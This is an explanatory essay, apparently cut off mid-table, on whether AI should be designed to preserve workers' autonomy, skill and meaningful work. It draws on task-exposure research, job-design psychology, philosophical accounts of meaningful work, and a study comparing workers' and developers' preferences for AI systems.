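# Should AI be designed around workers' needs and meaningful work, or only to automate tasks?

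## What would it mean to design AI around workers' needs?

Worker-centred design of artificial intelligence (AI) treats workers' agency, skill and well-being as goals or constraints alongside output, and gives workers a say in setting them. Agency means workers' control over how they do a task and over its result. The approach responds to a narrower aim. MIT Sloan observed in 2026 that much corporate adoption of AI aims to do existing tasks faster, cheaper or with fewer people. Critics of that aim mostly accept that productivity matters, but they argue that people also get something from their tasks besides pay, and that a system's design affects how much of it they keep.

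A marketing specialist, for example, might once have talked to customers, worked out the angle, drafted the copy and followed each campaign through to its results. Now an AI system writes the drafts. She picks one, corrects the facts, tones down a claim that the lawyers would reject, and moves on to the next. She produces ten campaigns a month instead of four, and she doesn't miss spending afternoons cutting one text to fit a dozen formats. But she rarely uses the writing skill that got her the job, and the campaigns feel less like hers. The number of campaigns doesn't show whether this change is good for her. It might be, since some people would gladly give up the writing.

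### Tasks, exposure and a disputed line

Economists who study such changes start by dividing jobs into tasks, the individual activities that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call "the building blocks of work" in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. The usual source of task lists is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The version used in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists 18,796 tasks across 923 occupations, marks each as core or supplementary, and records how often people do it.

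AI exposure is the degree to which current or near-term AI could plausibly do a task or greatly speed it up, whether or not anyone already uses AI for it. Researchers measure it differently. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues scored a task 1 if a language model alone could double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model needed extra software, and 0 otherwise. Ranjit and colleagues count a task as exposed if it falls in the top quarter of a patent-based index. In March 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, combined the 2023 scores with records of how people use Claude. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, while actual use of Claude covered 33%.

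Anthropic's measure of AI exposure ranks market research analysts and marketing specialists fifth, at 64.8%. EMARKETER's *Marketing specialists land in top 10 jobs at risk due to AI* misreads this figure as the share of their tasks that AI can handle. Anthropic counts a feasible task only if Claude sees enough work-related use for it, gives automated use full weight and augmentative use half weight, and averages over the time people spend on each task. An occupation in which AI helped with every task but took over none would therefore score at most 50%. A score of 64.8% does imply that some people hand some marketing tasks over entirely, but it is not a forecast of job losses. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes more generally that exposure alone does not establish whether a firm will adopt AI, whether it will assign AI a given task, or whether a worker will lose a job.

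These measures depend heavily on the terms "automated" and "augmentative". AI automates a task when it does the whole task with little or no human involvement, and augments a worker when it supports a person who keeps the main responsibility and makes the decisions. The specialist's employer would call her new job augmented, since she approves every campaign. She could reply that AI has automated the writing and left her the proofreading. Both descriptions are accurate, and they differ only in whether the task is "produce a campaign" or "write the copy".

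Statistics on AI use have the same problem. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) examined 3,364 patterns of Claude use and classed 78.7% as augmentation. That total includes feedback loops, in which a person sends the output back for another attempt, and these make up 32.5% of all patterns. Counting them as automation, on the view that the model is still doing the work, would lower the augmentation share to 46.2%.

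A model's role also seems to depend heavily on who sets it up and for what. Anthropic (2025) found that conversations on Claude.ai, where individuals type their own requests, split almost evenly between automation and augmentation. In traffic through the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software, 77% of transcripts showed automation and 12% augmentation. This is not a clean comparison of what firms and workers want, because the API lends itself to hands-off work.

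Other researchers draw the line between automation and augmentation elsewhere, or drop it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) counts a step as automated only if its output feeds another AI step rather than a person. By that rule, the specialist's AI drafts count as augmented, however little she changes them. Acemoglu and colleagues replace the distinction with five kinds of technology, sorted by their effect on the value of human expertise. Their example is Hollywood screenwriters, who welcomed word processors but resisted AI, including with a long strike in 2023. Both technologies automate something, but word processors saved labour on peripheral tasks, while AI threatened to turn screenwriting itself into a cheap commodity. The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can sort technologies this way in advance. He points out that a tool that lets novices do experts' work may cut the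 experts' pay, but teaching everyone to read also cut experts' pay, and nobody calls universal schooling anti-worker.

There is also an objection to starting from tasks at all. Willems, Hotan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI*, criticise a "reductionist view of work" that treats tasks as separate parts a firm can replace one at a time. They cite the Dutch police, who introduced an algorithm to predict crime and then needed people to interpret its output for management. Those interpreters became a new occupational group with real influence over what officers did in the field, and a list of the old tasks would not have included their job. The specialist's tasks also depend on one another. She edits well partly because she used to write, and she wrote well partly because she talked to customers. Task lists are still hard to beat for comparing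 thousands of jobs, but to judge what one job is like to do, it helps to look at how its tasks fit together.

### What people get from their work

"Meaningful work" can mean work that the worker finds worthwhile or work that is worthwhile by some objective standard. Surveys can only reach the worker's own view. Ranjit and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on the subject and wrote 33 questions for workers, most of which concern five things:

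- autonomy, the freedom to decide how to carry out a task;
- the use of skill, including judgment and creativity;
- contribution, or whether the task matters to the team or exists only "to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances";
- relationships with colleagues and clients;
- positive feeling, such as satisfaction or a sense of accomplishment.

They also asked whether people hold on to a task because they might lose influence or visibility by giving it up. This is a useful check because workers can be attached to a task for reasons that designers have no duty to protect. Their main finding is that the tasks workers associate with agency and happiness may be disproportionately exposed to AI, which makes the specialist's case of wider interest.

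An older model turns several of these dimensions into a single number. The organisational psychologists Hackman and Oldham (1974), in *The Job Diagnostic Survey*, argued that a job motivates people from within when they experience the work as meaningful, feel responsible for its outcome and know how well they are doing. Five characteristics of the job produce these states. Skill variety is the range of activities and talents that the job requires. Task identity is the degree to which a person completes a whole piece of work with a visible outcome, and task significance is its impact on other people. These three feed the sense of meaning. Autonomy, meaning discretion over schedule and procedure, produces responsibility. Feedback from the work itself produces knowledge of results. Workers rate each characteristic from 1 to 7, and the ratings combine as follows:

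motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

The score runs from 1 to 343. The specialist's ratings below are invented.

| Characteristic | Writing campaigns | Editing AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 5 | 3 |
| Task identity | 5 | 2 |
| Task significance | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 3 |
| Feedback | 5 | 5 |
| **Motivating potential** | **125** | **50** |

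Five is a reasonable starting rating for each characteristic. The 658 employees in Hackman and Oldham's sample rated their jobs, on average, between about 4.5 and 5.6 for variety, identity, significance and autonomy. After the change, the average of her ratings for variety, identity and significance is 10/3, and multiplying that by 3 and by 5 gives 50. Her score has fallen by 60%, from 125, although her output has more than doubled.

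In the formula, the loss of autonomy lowers the score more than the losses of variety and identity combined. Autonomy multiplies everything else, so a drop from 5 to 3 would cut the score to 75 even if nothing else changed. The losses in variety and identity together, with autonomy intact, would leave it at 83. With all three losses, even if the new system gave her instant data on every campaign and her feedback rating rose to the maximum of 7, her score would reach only 70. A designer who wanted to help her would do better to start with who decides the angle and the tone.

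The number deserves some caution. Calculating it means multiplying ratings as if they were quantities, which is a strong assumption. Outsiders also see a job differently from the person doing it, and scores from employees and their supervisors correlated at only 0.56. Hackman and Oldham also expected that people who care little about personal growth would find a high-scoring job uncomfortable. Their questionnaire does not measure productivity, so a high score does not imply more output.

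A firm that looks only at output can miss how new technology affects its workers. Hackman, Pearce and Wolfe (1978), in *Effects of changes in job characteristics on work attitudes and behaviors*, studied a department of a large bank that moved its records from a card file to computer tape in 1974 and redesigned its clerical jobs solely to suit the new system. Nobody at the bank had considered that the change might affect motivation. The researchers followed 22 groups of employees, each made up of people who had the same job as one another both before and after the change. The motivating potential of the work rose for five groups, by a median of 72 points, fell for twelve, by a median of 43, and barely changed for the other five. Satisfaction and internal motivation rose where the jobs had become richer and fell substantially where they had become poorer. Supervisors' ratings of performance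 did not change significantly in either case.

The study covered one bank, with complete data on 94 people over about half a year and no random assignment. Satisfaction with pay, supervision and job security also fell across the department, so some of the discontent had little to do with the content of the jobs. Still, an employer who tracked only performance would have missed what happened to the twelve groups. The result also doesn't support the hope that good jobs cover their own cost through better performance, because the enriched groups did not measurably perform better.

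### Why this is an alignment question

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the objective that people intend. At work, at least three parties have a stake in that objective. The deployer is the organisation that buys the system and puts it to use, and in the specialist's case it wants more campaigns at lower cost. The developer wants customers and strong results on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. The specialist, who is the user, wants to get through the week's work. She may also want to keep writing well and to have something to show for it, and a system can meet the deployer's objective without meeting hers.

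Following her instructions more closely would not close the gap. Each time she asks for a draft, the system gives her one, and each request is reasonable with a deadline approaching. But after a few hundred of them, she has a job she might never have chosen. She may not have had a choice anyway, because according to Ranjit and colleagues, managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide which tasks to expose to AI and how far to automate them before workers can consent or take part.

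Measured output is a fair proxy for a deployer's profit and for the goods and services that people want, but a poor one for what people want from the hours they spend working. Developers face a similar problem because they improve what their benchmarks measure. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes benchmarks that score a system's synergy with people and its value to them, to change developers' incentives.

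### Weak and strong versions of the claim

Designing AI around workers' needs would mean treating the quality of people's work as a goal or limit in its own right, alongside productivity. This is compatible with automating tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues, who want AI to raise the value of human expertise, say explicitly that automation is not "immoral or intrinsically undesirable". Driving a car and measuring one's blood glucose once took expertise, and most people are better off now that they don't. The specialist's dozen formats belong in the same category.

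Beyond that, supporters of the claim ask for quite different things. Suppose the firm could choose among three set-ups, again with invented figures:

| Set-up | Campaigns a month | Motivating potential |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts everything and the specialist approves | 10 | 50 |
| She sets the angle and tone, and AI drafts to her brief | 10 | 83 |
| She writes the copy, and AI does the research and formatting | 8 | 125 |

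On the weak version, when two designs produce the same output, designers should pick the one that leaves the better job, so the firm should prefer the design that scores 83 over the one that scores 50. The strong version accepts lower output for better work. It can favour the last row, where the firm gives up two campaigns a month for 42 points of motivating potential, or about 21 points for each campaign. A strong version can also set a minimum job quality that must be met however much output would be gained by going below it. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, works within a tradition that includes both versions. He describes design as a joint optimisation that balances human needs with efficiency, which leaves open how much output to give up for better work. He also endorses the principle that human needs take priority when people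 divide labour with machines, which is a strong version.

The weak version is open to dispute because it assumes that some designs are better for workers and equally productive, and that firms overlook them. An economist will ask why a firm would overlook such a design. The bank example suggests one answer, that nobody there was looking at how the change affected the jobs. We would need evidence to know how often this happens with AI, and if it is rare, the weak version changes very little.

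The strong version does not depend on that bet. Its defenders have to say who bears the cost of the two missing campaigns, whether the owners through lower profit, the customers through higher prices or the specialist through lower pay. They also have to account for differences among workers. A specialist who never much liked writing and would rather have shorter hours than more meaningful work has good reason to prefer the first row. If a firm imposed the third row on her for the sake of meaningful work, it would override the agency it meant to protect.

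## Why should meaning at work count when AI is designed?

Suppose the marketing specialist comes to like her new job. A year after the AI system took over the drafting, she approves ten campaigns a month, leaves on time and tells her friends she is happy. She has not written a paragraph of copy in months, and she suspects she would now do it badly. If nothing is wrong with this, anyone who wants AI to leave people with meaningful work only has to check that workers are content. If something is wrong, she doesn't feel it, and it is less obvious why an employer or a designer should care.

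### Testing accounts of meaningful work on a contented worker

Psychologists and management researchers mostly treat work as meaningful if the worker experiences it that way. On this experiential account the specialist's job passes, as long as she finds it meaningful and isn't merely comfortable in it. (People can like a job for its hours and still think it pointless.)

Samuel Mortimer, in *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, argues that people who look for meaningful work want more than the feeling of meaning. He imagines a job of mindless drudgery that comes with a pill to make it feel deeply meaningful. Someone could reasonably turn that job down for one that would feel less meaningful. Interviews with people in vocations support this. Zookeepers explain the meaning of their work by its contribution to conservation, and if it turned out to hinder conservation, they would presumably conclude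 that they had been mistaken about its meaning. The specialist could be mistaken too, if she takes pride in catching the system's errors without knowing that a second system rechecks every campaign and would have caught them all.

The pill example works better for someone choosing a job than for someone who already has one and likes it. If the specialist knows exactly what her approval is worth and is content anyway, this argument gives no reason to object to her job.

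Other philosophers think meaning depends on features of the work itself, whatever the worker feels, but they disagree about which features count. Some name the development of people's capabilities, some a contribution to society, and some autonomy, which overlaps heavily with agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor*, philosophers in the Kantian tradition call work meaningful to the extent that people enter it freely, use their own judgment in it and can pursue some ends of their own. The specialist's job develops her capabilities poorly, because her hardest skill goes unused. It may contribute more to society than before, if the six extra campaigns are good for anyone. Her autonomy depends largely on whether she can reject a whole angle or only a sentence. A designer who wants to protect objectively meaningful work therefore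 has to choose a theory first, and the choice will change the design.

Mortimer argues that objective accounts of meaningful work leave out the person doing it. People who want meaningful work usually want to bring about the good themselves, and a list of job features doesn't explain why. Leibniz and Newton, for example, both cared about calculus but quarrelled over who had discovered it. Mortimer also describes a worker choosing between a disability rights group and a charity that provides mosquito nets. The two jobs are equally worthwhile, stimulating and independent. Once she commits herself to disability rights, that job is meaningful for her in a way the other isn't, although neither job has changed.

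He builds a commitment-based account from cases like this. A commitment, in the sense he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, is an act of will by which someone puts herself behind a cause, an occupation, a place or a person. It gives her a new reason to pursue certain work, and that reason makes the work meaningful. The same job can therefore be meaningful for one colleague and not for another. If the specialist had committed herself to writing well, her new job no longer serves the commitment that made her work meaningful, however pleasant it is. If a colleague had committed himself to the hospital that their campaigns raise money for, his work is still as meaningful as it was.

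Lapsed commitments are harder to judge. On Mortimer's account, a commitment lasts only as long as a person keeps it up, so a specialist who has stopped caring about writing has no complaint today, even if she stopped caring because the job gave her no chance to write. She may have merely adapted to a worse job, but people who want meaningful work may have adapted too. The philosopher Michael Cholbi regards the desire for work itself as an adaptive preference, meaning one that people form because their circumstances offer them little else. A designer who dismisses the contented worker's feelings as adaptation therefore can't take the discontented worker's feelings at face value.

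### Does AI take away achievement?

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm give a reason for concern that applies regardless of how the specialist feels. In 2021 they argued that achievement is a key part of meaningful work and that automation opens "achievement gaps", places in a job where people used to achieve something and no longer can. They judge an achievement by the value of the result, how far the person caused it other than by luck, how much effort, time or training it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. Automation tends to lower the first three and mostly doesn't affect voluntariness.

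Danaher and Nyholm expect people who maintain machines or follow a machine's orders to lose the most meaning from their work. Supervisors keep more because they set the plan, but they can lose some too when the system finds its own way of carrying it out. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played moves that surprised the people who built it, and Danaher and Nyholm deny that those moves were the programmers' doing in any meaningful sense. A marketing specialist who picks an AI-written draft is in a similar position, because she didn't write the line that sells the product and spent about a minute on the work.

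Some experimental evidence suggests that people care about who did the work as well as how good it is. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) found in *When AI Does the Work* that crediting identical creative work to AI rather than to a human affected how much meaning people derived from a task and how much effort they were willing to put in. Because the work was identical, its quality can't explain the effect. This was a survey experiment, though, and the results may not hold over a year in a job.

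Lucas Scripter, in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2024), accepts this theory of achievement and agrees that some achievement gaps will open. But he argues that Danaher and Nyholm can't conclude that work as a whole will offer less achievement unless automation removes more opportunities for it than it creates, and he finds no adequate case that it does.

Automation can create opportunities through what Scripter calls achievement spread. A machine takes over a subordinate task, and less skilled people then do better at the goal which that task serves. If AI can diagnose cancer, a few elite specialists lose their advantage, but a doctor in rural West Virginia can match the diagnoses of a university hospital in New York and save patients who would otherwise have died. Scripter argues that healing would remain an achievement, rather than become as easy as a touch of the hand, because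 diagnosis is one task in a job that otherwise stays hard. He expects achievement to spread where the automated task is subordinate, where other demanding tasks surround it, and where one person's success doesn't diminish another's.

Automation can also free up time for other achievements, an effect Scripter calls an achievement swap. Economists once put much of their effort into difficult calculations, and statistical software let them spend it on modelling instead. Cash machines let bank tellers spend less time counting out money and more time advising customers.

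Marketing is a poor fit for achievement spread. The system lets novices produce competent campaigns, but campaigns compete for the same customers' attention, whereas cured patients don't compete in this way, so part of a novice's gain in marketing comes at someone else's expense. The specialist could still have had a swap if her firm had let her use the hours she saved on drafting to talk to customers, but it put them into six more campaigns a month. The software would have supported either choice, so the firm that deployed it largely determined whether she was left with a gap or a swap.

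Scripter also thinks Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe one of their main examples, the Amazon warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm. Choosing a route was never much of an achievement, and the work is still physically hard. The worker has lost control over his movements and is under surveillance that can get him fired. Scripter calls this an autonomy gap. The label affects the remedy, because a manager who thinks the workers lack achievement might give awards to the fastest pickers without giving anyone more control over their movements.

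### What people say they work for

For *What is Work For?* (2026), Julian Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, in partnership with the research organisation More in Common. Of those surveyed, 81% said they were satisfied with their jobs. He also sorted workers by what mainly attaches them to their jobs.

| Main motive | Share of workers | What they value |
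|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 33% | Purpose, learning, contributing to society |
| Transactional | 26% | Pay and benefits |
| Community | 23% | Belonging and socialising |
| Status | 17% | Recognition and prestige |

About three in four workers value their job mainly for something other than pay, but only a third value it mainly for the work itself. That is far fewer than the 81% who are satisfied with their jobs, so satisfaction is a poor measure of meaning. These motives matter for design because different tools threaten different ones. Automating the skilled part of a job is most likely to hurt people who value the work itself, while a chatbot that replaces questions to colleagues could do more harm to those who value time with coworkers. Jacobs found that the four groups of workers, sorted by main motive, were spread evenly across income levels and occupations, which counts against the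 idea that only well-paid professionals care about more than money.

Jacobs also asked what guaranteed income, as a share of current salary, would persuade people to leave their jobs. Most would leave for their full salary, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it, with similar shares among low (21%), middle (18%) and high earners (22%). The median worker with intrinsic motives would leave for 80% of their salary, compared with 70% for the median transactional worker. After adjusting for income, occupation, country and other characteristics, he estimates an average difference of only about two percentage points, or five to six when he accounts for the nearly one in four intrinsically motivated workers who refused even the highest offer.

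Taken at face value, the results imply that the typical worker with intrinsic motives would give up a fifth of her income to be free of her job. She values free time more than whatever meaning she finds at work, which is a problem for the view that meaningful work should take priority over money. Yet for one worker in five, even a higher income did not make up for losing the job. Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if AI displaces many workers, but could still fail to compensate them for what they lose.

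Nobody who answered had to quit, and people may be bad at predicting how they would feel a year later. Some may have doubted that the guarantee would last, and others may have said they would stay because it sounds respectable. The question is also about leaving a job altogether, while AI design mostly changes what people do in jobs they keep. A survey that Mortimer cites is closer to that situation. In it, American workers said they would give up, on average, as much as 23% of their future lifetime earnings for work that was always meaningful. That answer is hypothetical too, and no employer offers such a job. Google DeepMind, which develops the kind of systems the paper discusses, supported Jacobs's survey, and he is affiliated with both the company and the University of Oxford. Still, a company that sells automation would probably not have wanted to find that money may not make up for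 lost work.

The 26% who work mainly for pay have a fair objection to giving up output for better work, since the cost may come out of their wages. That is a good argument against imposing one standard of meaningful work on everyone, but a weaker one for designing by output alone, because the other three quarters would then bear the loss. Since motives vary within pay levels and occupations, an employer can't tell from job titles which workers would mind and would have to ask them.

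### Could people find the same goods outside work?

Danaher, in other writings, goes further and argues that paid work is generally bad for people. They can also achieve excellence, contribute to society, belong to a community and gain status outside it, and could do so more freely if machines did the jobs. In *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), the economist Daniel Susskind argues that the link between work and meaning depends on the person, the job, the place and the period. People may find meaning in their jobs largely because that is where they spend their time. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* gives the example of eighteenth-century aristocrats, who didn't work for pay or look to work for meaning, and whose life at court revolved around their relationships with one another. On this view, a good income and free time might serve people better than even the best-designed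 tools.

Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, grants that the link is contingent but argues that this should not console workers now. Part of his reason is that where a job is the usual way to contribute and earn respect, someone who loses it loses more than a way to fill the day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prolonged unemployment damages physical and mental health, though this doesn't prove that work itself is good for people. Lost income and stigma could cause some of the damage, and both might shrink in a society where few people had jobs.

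The rest of his reason is that people build their identities around particular projects over many years and can't switch at will. A displaced designer may agree that making music is worthwhile and still get nothing from it, because she has neither the training nor the interest. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem. It applies to the aristocrats too, who had grown up in the life they led. Rapid change makes the problem worse. If self-driving trucks replaced long-haul drivers within a few years, people who think of themselves as truckers would lose that identity along with their wages and have little time to build another.

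This reply weakens with time, because people who have never had a career won't grieve for losing one. Scripter applies it only to the transition to a mature society without work. It supports slowing that transition and protecting people in mid-career, but not preserving paid work forever.

A simpler reply is that most AI tools change people's jobs without reducing their hours. The specialist still works forty hours a week, so telling her to find meaning in the evenings doesn't help much. The objection has force where automation gives people more free time and enough income to use it.

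It isn't clear that people want to trade work for income as public policy. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti reports polling in which Americans preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income as a response to job loss. This seems to conflict with Jacobs's finding that most people would leave work if they were still paid their full salary. But Jacobs offered people a sum tied to their own pay, while a universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, which for many would mean a large cut.

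### Is it paternalistic to favour meaningful work?

Many liberal philosophers hold that the state should be neutral between reasonable ideas of the good life. In 1987 Richard Arneson used this principle to argue against state support for meaningful work. He imagined an economy in which workers run their own firms, everyone shares the benefits and burdens fairly, and production is efficient. Even there, he argued, the state should not intervene to give more people meaningful work. People reasonably want many things from economic life, and favouring this one "unfairly privileges certain preferences", in the words of his later summary in For Work / Against Work's *Market Socialism*. For example, a law that made every marketing firm let its staff write the copy would serve specialists who love writing at the expense of those who would rather have the money.

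Arneson's argument depends heavily on the economy he imagined, where workers control their firms and so have a say in whether they do dull, well-paid work. The specialist had no such say. The argument counts against forcing meaningful work on people who could have chosen it and didn't, but it does little to defend letting the deployer choose for workers.

Arneson later rejected his own conclusion. In *Meaningful Work and Market Socialism Revisited* (2009), he finds it plausible that a good life includes meaningful work and that people owe one another a fair distribution of good lives. The state might then promote meaningful work because some ways of living are better than others, because people sometimes choose badly for themselves, or out of fairness to those who are worse off. In *Reply to Arneson*, Keat notes with approval that Arneson had by then given up state neutrality. Liberals who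 want to keep neutrality need a different argument for promoting meaningful work.

Beate Roessler's *Meaningful Work* (2012) argues from autonomy. She claims that work helps to shape people's sense of who they are and what is worth doing. If so, a wish for meaningful work isn't just a taste, like a wish for a bigger car. A job that leaves no room for judgment may make someone worse at directing the rest of her life, and a liberal state has reason to care about that whatever it thinks of the job itself. Althorpe's *Meaningful work, nonperfectionism, and reciprocity* finds liberal defences of this kind unconvincing because they rely on the effects of work in present-day economies, which limits their appeal. A specialist who is content in such a job may illustrate the problem, if she runs a choir and a household with undiminished judgment. Althorpe would base the case on reciprocity instead,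 and treats meaningful work as "a person-engaging social contribution".

The liberal philosopher John Rawls also gives neutralists a reason to care about meaningful work. He thought that lacking the opportunity for it undermines self-respect, by which he meant a person's belief that her plan of life is worth pursuing and within her reach. People need that belief whatever their plan is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a just society might therefore have to act as an employer of last resort. His argument would support offering meaningful work to people who can't otherwise find it, without requiring anyone to accept it.

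### What designers, employers and the state owe workers

Designers have the least authority to decide what is meaningful, and according to Mortimer they also lack the information. They can't see a worker's commitments, which may differ between two people who use the same tool. But designers can't avoid influencing how people work. A tool that opens with a finished draft makes it easy to stop writing, while one that opens with a blank page and an offer of help makes it easy to continue. Designers have good reason to let workers switch between the two where this is easy to provide. They don't need a theory of meaning for this, only to see, as Scripter did in the warehouse, that people have reason to mind losing control of their work even when it involved little achievement.

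Employers know more about their workers and owe them more. Mortimer denies that a firm must provide meaningful work, since only the worker's own commitment can make it meaningful, but he thinks a firm has an imperfect duty not to undermine it. Such a duty leaves some latitude in how to meet it and can give way to stronger reasons. He compares the firm to someone who shares a computer with a friend and starts a long, optional update just as the friend needs it to enter a competition. That person had no duty to help the friend enter, but does wrong by blocking the entry for no good reason. A firm that automates the writing because it would otherwise close has a good reason, while one that does so because the software came set up that way is more like the person who started the update.

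Mortimer also suggests that hiding the true nature of people's work can undermine their commitments. If an employer let the specialist believe her checks mattered when a second system had made them redundant, it would wrong her even if she never found out and stayed happy. If she knows the facts and no longer cares about writing, her employer has not wronged her in this way. Firms have little financial reason to track the difference, and Joshua Gans has modelled the lost meaning as a cost that inventors impose on workers without paying for it.

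The state needs stronger reasons than a designer or an employer, because it can compel people. To prescribe what jobs must contain, it would need something like Arneson's later view that meaningful work is part of a good life, or a broader argument from autonomy than Althorpe thinks is available. Helping people through the loss of a career is easier to justify, because Rawls's point about self-respect and Scripter's about identity both support it without implying that everyone should want a career. A law that gave the specialist a say before the system arrived would be even easier to reconcile with state neutrality, because she could still choose to hand over the writing, but her employer couldn't make that decision without her.

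## Does AI take over the tasks workers value, and do developers build what workers want?

The marketing specialist would gladly give up the dozen formats but would rather keep the writing. If AI could do only the formatting, she would have little to fear from it, and nobody would need to design it around her wishes. So it matters whether the tasks AI can do tend to be ones people like, and whether developers want the same things from AI as its users do. Ranjit and colleagues studied both questions with one set of tasks. They report that AI may most affect the tasks in which workers feel freer and happier, and that developers favour traits in AI systems that workers don't want.

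### Comparing exposed tasks with the rest

The researchers started from O\*NET and had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, pick out the occupations and tasks that people can do on a computer. GPT-4o dropped some occupations that AI is clearly affecting, such as nursing, so the researchers exempted 427 occupations from the filter by hand and ended up with 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations. They then recruited American workers through Prolific, a platform that pays people to join online studies, and kept only tasks that at least three workers knew very well. This left 202 workers, who rated 171 tasks from 22 occupations by answering the 33 questions about what a task is like to do and 12 more about how an AI system for it should behave. A separate group of 197 developers answered the 12 questions about AI.

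A sample of 171 tasks can't represent the whole economy, so the researchers had GPT-4o answer for people they had not reached. They prompted it to respond as, for example, a lawyer reflecting on her own work, and to give a short reason and a rating for every question. GPT-4o did this for all 10,131 tasks, answering as a worker and as a developer. The large-scale results for "workers" are therefore GPT-4o's predictions of what workers would answer.

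The measure of exposure comes from *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* by Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2023). They compared the text of each O\*NET task with 24,758 US patent filings on AI from 2015 to 2022. Their software turns each text into numbers that represent its meaning, finds the patent closest to the task and scores the match. Tasks in the top quarter of scores count as exposed. After further restricting the set to computer work, Ranjit and colleagues had 3,179 exposed tasks to compare with 2,349 less exposed ones.

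For each of the 33 questions, they fitted a regression of this form:

standardised rating = baseline + β × exposure + sector effect + occupation effect + error

Exposure is 1 for an exposed task and 0 for a less exposed one, so β is the average gap between the two groups. The sector and occupation effects adjust for the possibility that, for example, art directors rate all their work as more creative than accountants do. A gap counted as notable if it was statistically significant after a correction for testing many questions and was at least 0.1 points on the five-point scale. Seven questions met both conditions.

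| Statement about the task | Gap in points | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| It requires new ideas | +0.29 | +0.23 |
| It makes me feel happy and positive | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| I am free to decide how to do it | +0.11 | +0.19 |
| It makes me feel socially supported | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| It helps me build relationships | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| It requires responding to people's emotions | −0.21 | −0.14 |
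| It benefits from meeting in person | −0.23 | −0.18 |

A plus sign means that exposed tasks scored higher. Typical exposed tasks include an art director's first layouts and an actuary's probability tables, while less exposed ones include counselling a student and mentoring a new colleague. The pattern runs against the common expectation that automation takes over routine work and leaves people the interesting parts.

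### How far the exposure result holds

The gaps are small, and the one for freedom barely passes an already low threshold. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen exposed task would score higher on happiness than a randomly chosen less exposed one about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if exposure made no difference. Ranjit and colleagues reply that their figures average over all sectors and that the differences are often larger within single sectors. That is relevant to someone who works in the arts, but it doesn't change the small gaps across the economy as a whole.

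The table omits the survey's questions about whether a task feels meaningful and worthwhile, gives a sense of accomplishment or feels pointless, none of which showed a notable gap. So people seem to feel slightly freer and happier doing exposed tasks, but there is no sign that these tasks mean more to them. Ranjit and colleagues go well beyond these results when they warn of "mass demoralization", by which they mean a loss of meaning and ownership in daily work.

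The largest gap, in creativity, did not hold up in the most important check, which repeated the comparison using only the real workers' ratings of the 171 tasks. The other six gaps reappeared, but workers did not rate the exposed tasks as notably more creative. The researchers suggest that people underestimated how much novelty their tasks involve and that GPT-4o drew finer distinctions. Even if they are right about the tasks, the study set out to measure how workers see their work, so the workers' own ratings should take precedence.

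Other checks on GPT-4o give mixed results. Agreement between raters, measured by the intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.634 to 0.742 when the researchers added GPT-4o to the workers as one more rater. But adding GPT-4o's ratings after shuffling them across tasks still raised the score by 0.079, so nearly three quarters of the 0.108 gain came from adding a steady rater of any kind. GPT-4o's ratings were also more positive than people's. On questions about flourishing, it gave human resources specialists' orientation sessions for new staff 3.5 out of 4, while people gave them 1.7. The regression's confidence intervals are narrow because it covers thousands of tasks, but they don't account for the risk that GPT-4o misjudges how workers feel.

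The comparison group is also imperfect. The researchers meant to compare computer tasks with one another, but their examples of less exposed tasks include oral surgery and giving visitors directions in a courthouse. Part of the gap in face-to-face contact may simply reflect the difference between desk work and hands-on work.

The patent index is probably the weakest part of this evidence. Its patents stop in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a task can score highly because a patent uses similar language. For example, the machine-tool operators' task of entering new specifications into a computer matched a patent for recording network changes on a blockchain. Septiandri and colleagues list cardiovascular technicians and air traffic controllers among the most affected occupations and proofreaders among the least affected. But the AI experts whom Shao, Zope and colleagues asked in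 early 2025 for *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) mostly thought that AI could do proofreaders' tasks alone. The gaps in happiness and freedom might look different under a measure made for language models, such as the 2023 scores by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues.

Exposure is also not use, as Anthropic's figures for Claude showed, so the comparison tells us only which tasks AI could reach.

### Do developers want different systems from workers?

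Each of the 12 questions about AI systems paired two contrasting traits, and people rated where between them a system for a given task should fall. Ranjit and colleagues subtracted developers' ratings from workers' ratings and averaged the differences within each of 19 sectors. They counted a sector as misaligned on a trait if the average gap was statistically significant and at least half a point. By this measure, they report that workers want straightforward, tolerant and practical systems, while developers aim for polite, strict and imaginative ones.

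The table shows these three pairs and a fourth, on whether a system should explain its decisions or make them fast. The sector columns use GPT-4o's ratings for the large set of tasks, and the last two columns use people's ratings for the small set.

| Pair of traits | Sectors with a notable gap | Average gap in those sectors | Average gap among real people | Rank among the 12 pairs, real people |
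|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward or polite | 16 | 1.62 | 1.21 | 2 |
| Tolerant or strict | 5 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 7 |
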